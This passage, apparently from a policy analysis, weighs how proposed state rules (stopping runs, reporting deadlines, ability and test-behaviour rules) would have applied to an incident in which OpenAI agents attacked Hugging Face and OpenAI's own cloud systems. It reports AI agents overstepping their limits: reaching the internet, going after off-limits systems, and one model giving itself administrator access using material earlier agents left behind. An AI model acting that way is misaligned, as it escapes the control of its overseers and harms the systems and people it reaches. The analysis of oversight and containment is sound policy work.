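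If all of that had failed, Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 would have started a 48-hour search by every large developer. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server among the evidence. If they had found it by July 16, OpenAI could have identified its agents by July 18, a day before the attack on its own cloud systems. Axios reports that in a separate test on the day of that attack, another internal model gave itself administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping only the model that had attacked Hugging Face would not have prevented this, which is why the design stops every run that could use the same route.

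The reporting deadlines would have barely changed when the public found out. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on July 20, so the state's notice would have been due by July 23 and the full report by September 18. The company disclosed this publicly on July 21 and published its technical report on August 26. But the state would have gained direct access to the records, including those from May and June that OpenAI largely left out of the METR and Redwood investigation.

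The ability rule probably would not have helped, because OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical and underestimated the research model behind most of the attack. The test-behavior rule might have helped, because Sol went after off-limits systems 56 percent of the time in one test, but OpenAI built that test only after the intrusion.

Most of the protection would therefore have come from stopping work when agents reached the internet, but that rule would interrupt a lot of harmless training if agents got out often. Such interruptions should be rare, because OpenAI now has two independent layers of blocking, either of which it says would have prevented the September breach. If interruptions were common, the blocking would be failing, and OpenAI would have good reason to stop work.
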